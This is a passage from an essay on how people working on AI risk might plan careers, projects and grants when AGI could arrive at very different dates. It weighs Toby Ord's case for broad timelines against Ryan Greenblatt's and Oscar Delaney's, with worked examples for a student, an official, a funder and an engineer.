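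Other guesses affect the result more. If only 5 percent of the important decisions come before 2029, and the other 10 percent come after 2036, the degree comes out ahead by 63 to 60 even with an early weight of 3. The options would tie at 90 if the degree doubled her effectiveness, and they would also tie if she managed 60 percent of her normal useful work while studying. Few people could do that during a taught course in policy, but a doctoral student in AI safety might, because her research is itself useful work. Levin's assumption that somebody who starts in an entry-level job gets no better at it favors the degree, since two years in a policy office is also a kind of training.

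### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord's newer essay, *Broad Timelines* (2026), argues that nobody should plan around a single date, because well-informed people disagree too much and most of them are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is famous for expecting AI early, gives only a 27 percent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all mental tasks by the end of 2028, and a 10 percent chance that this will take more than 25 years. Ord is 80 percent confident that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. By this he means AI that is doubling the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned.

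If advanced AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have changed presidents at least once, other companies may be in the lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore warns against plans that work only in today's conditions. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that he worries about people sacrificing their principles to please whichever politicians or companies are currently most powerful. He added that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project if it were ten years away.

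Ord also thinks the field undervalues slow projects, such as writing books, founding research fields, finishing doctorates and rising to senior posts in government. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so he estimates that a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now meets people who work on these risks because they read it. When Allan Dafoe told him about AI governance ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

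The 80 percent figure is too high, because it assumes that the book does all its good in the fifth year. If the good were spread evenly over the following ten years, the figure would be roughly 60 percent on Ord's own dates. His examples are also projects that succeeded, and he started them when AI was further off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the summary of his interview with Wiblin, he has since accepted that a five-year project might lose half its expected value. But he argues that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

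In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but still thought most people should plan for early arrival. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. He thinks effort achieves more in the early scenarios, partly because they are riskier and partly because people think better about concrete, nearby problems. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early. Oscar Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that it is easier to switch from an early plan to a late one than the other way round, because late arrival leaves time to switch. The exceptions are projects that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a movement.

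Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to. Suppose someone is choosing between an immediately useful job and a project that achieves nothing for five years. The table shows how many times as much good as the job the project must do, if it finishes before AI arrives, to be the better choice.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Early work has no extra leverage | Early work has three times the leverage |
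|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 2 | 4 |

The two men are forecasting different milestones, and AI could automate AI research some time before it transforms the world, so the table makes their disagreement about dates look larger than it is. A project that would do ten times as much good as the job is worth choosing in all four cases, while one that would do one and a half times as much is worth choosing only in the first. The plan therefore depends mostly on how often a slow project is several times better than the alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI's arrival. If that is roughly right, it would be a mistake either to ignore the dates or to refuse every slow project.

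There is some reason to prefer Greenblatt's row. Ord gave his median of 2038 in early July, before the autumn's results in mathematics, and most forecasters have recently underestimated AI.

A different objection to planning for early arrival, from one of Ord's readers, is that Anthropic and other companies use it to justify their work. According to this reader, they argue that powerful AI may come soon, so careful people should be building the most advanced systems, and then they make those systems more advanced. Greenblatt thinks that work aimed at early dates rarely does much harm if AI comes late. That seems right for most research and policy work, but not for building more capable systems, which could make powerful AI arrive sooner.

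The best date to plan for may also depend on how dangerous you think AI is. Delaney argues that if you think catastrophe is unlikely, most of the danger probably lies in AI arriving unusually early, and you should prepare for that. If you think catastrophe is almost certain, the worlds that survive are probably ones where AI came late, and you might do more good by preparing for those. As a rough answer, he suggests planning for the date by which you think there is a 30 percent chance of AGI. That date is about early 2029 using Greenblatt's probabilities for automated research, and about 2033 using Ord's for transformative AI.

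### A student, an official and a funder

A student who has just started university may not have graduated by 2029. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd guesses that if the student then spent ten years working her way up in government, she might be 10 or even 100 times more able to help than when she graduated. Her ability to help rises with time while the leverage of the work falls, so she should aim for the date when the combination of the two is best. Todd thinks that for most young people this date is somewhat later than the earliest scenarios for advanced AI.

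Levin's weights can be used to test this. Someone who works at a constant level throughout scores 103 before rescaling. If the student instead achieves nothing until the end of 2036 and is ten times as effective afterwards, she scores 133, so the slow route scores higher even though Levin's weights are very unfavourable to it. But most people who enter government don't become influential. If she had a one in three chance of becoming ten times as effective and would otherwise stay at the ordinary level, her expected score would be only 53. This calculation understates the value of both routes, since she would do some good on the way up and the person who started at once would gain seniority too. Still, it shows that she needs a good chance of reaching an influential post, and evidence about that chance would be more useful to her than another forecast of AGI.

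*Why AGI could be here soon*, from 80,000 Hours, suggests that people early in their careers look for an entry-level job or fellowship right away, and otherwise spend one to three years building a skill that suits them. For those considering a doctorate, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that finding the right path can easily matter more than matching it to the median forecast for AGI. That argument was sensible when the median was further off, and it still holds for a student who would do useful research from her first year, but it is much weaker for one who would spend three years on coursework and an unrelated thesis.

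The calculation is nearly the reverse for a mid-career official, who already has colleagues who trust her and a say in decisions. Another five years would improve her position much less than the student's. Delaney thinks people in key government roles should concentrate on very short timelines, even if they assign the same probabilities to arrival dates as a school pupil who should concentrate on longer ones. For the official, that means work she can finish in a year or two, such as a detailed plan for reducing the risk with existing techniques. Taking two years off for a degree would be a poor choice. Ord's view doesn't change this much, because he thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while the AI safety community may be neglecting the late scenarios. The official's country also matters, because Delaney expects US policy to be important whenever AI arrives and policy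 in middle-sized powers to matter more if it takes longer.

A funder can divide people among several possible arrival dates. On the doubling model, which divides people in proportion to importance, Levin's weighted shares would put 44 of every 100 people into work that produces results before 2029, 24 into work that does so by 2032, 19 by 2036 and 13 later. The next grant should go to whichever group is furthest below its share. Ord suspects that the field as a whole focuses too much on early dates, while Levin isn't sure that the current balance is far wrong. Delaney suggests measuring how the effort is divided, and a large funder could start by asking each grantee when it expects results.

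The slow projects that Taylor and MacAskill say a funder might support include building up AI safety research in China, reaching school and university students, and backing political candidates for junior offices from which they could rise. The people who run such projects needn't hedge. Ord would prefer each person to specialise in what she is well placed to do, while the field makes sure that somebody is preparing for every plausible date. He adds that people dread finding that AI has made years of their work obsolete, but that feeling foolish afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

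The training programme is the engineer's offer that depends most on when advanced AI arrives, because recruiting makes up for the time it takes only if there are nearly five years left. Ord would put the chance of having that long at about 80 percent, and Greenblatt at about 50 percent. The legislator's bill could matter whenever advanced AI arrives, provided the engineer joins before drafting starts.

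Whichever job she takes, she also has to decide how hard to work. Ord compares the situation to a race that might be a sprint or a marathon. Suppose that giving up her evenings and weekends would let her do a quarter more work, but would exhaust her so much that she left the field after three years. She would have done 3.75 years' worth of work, and a colleague who kept normal hours would overtake her nine months after she left. Under both Greenblatt's and Ord's forecasts, it is more likely than not that advanced AI will not have arrived by then.
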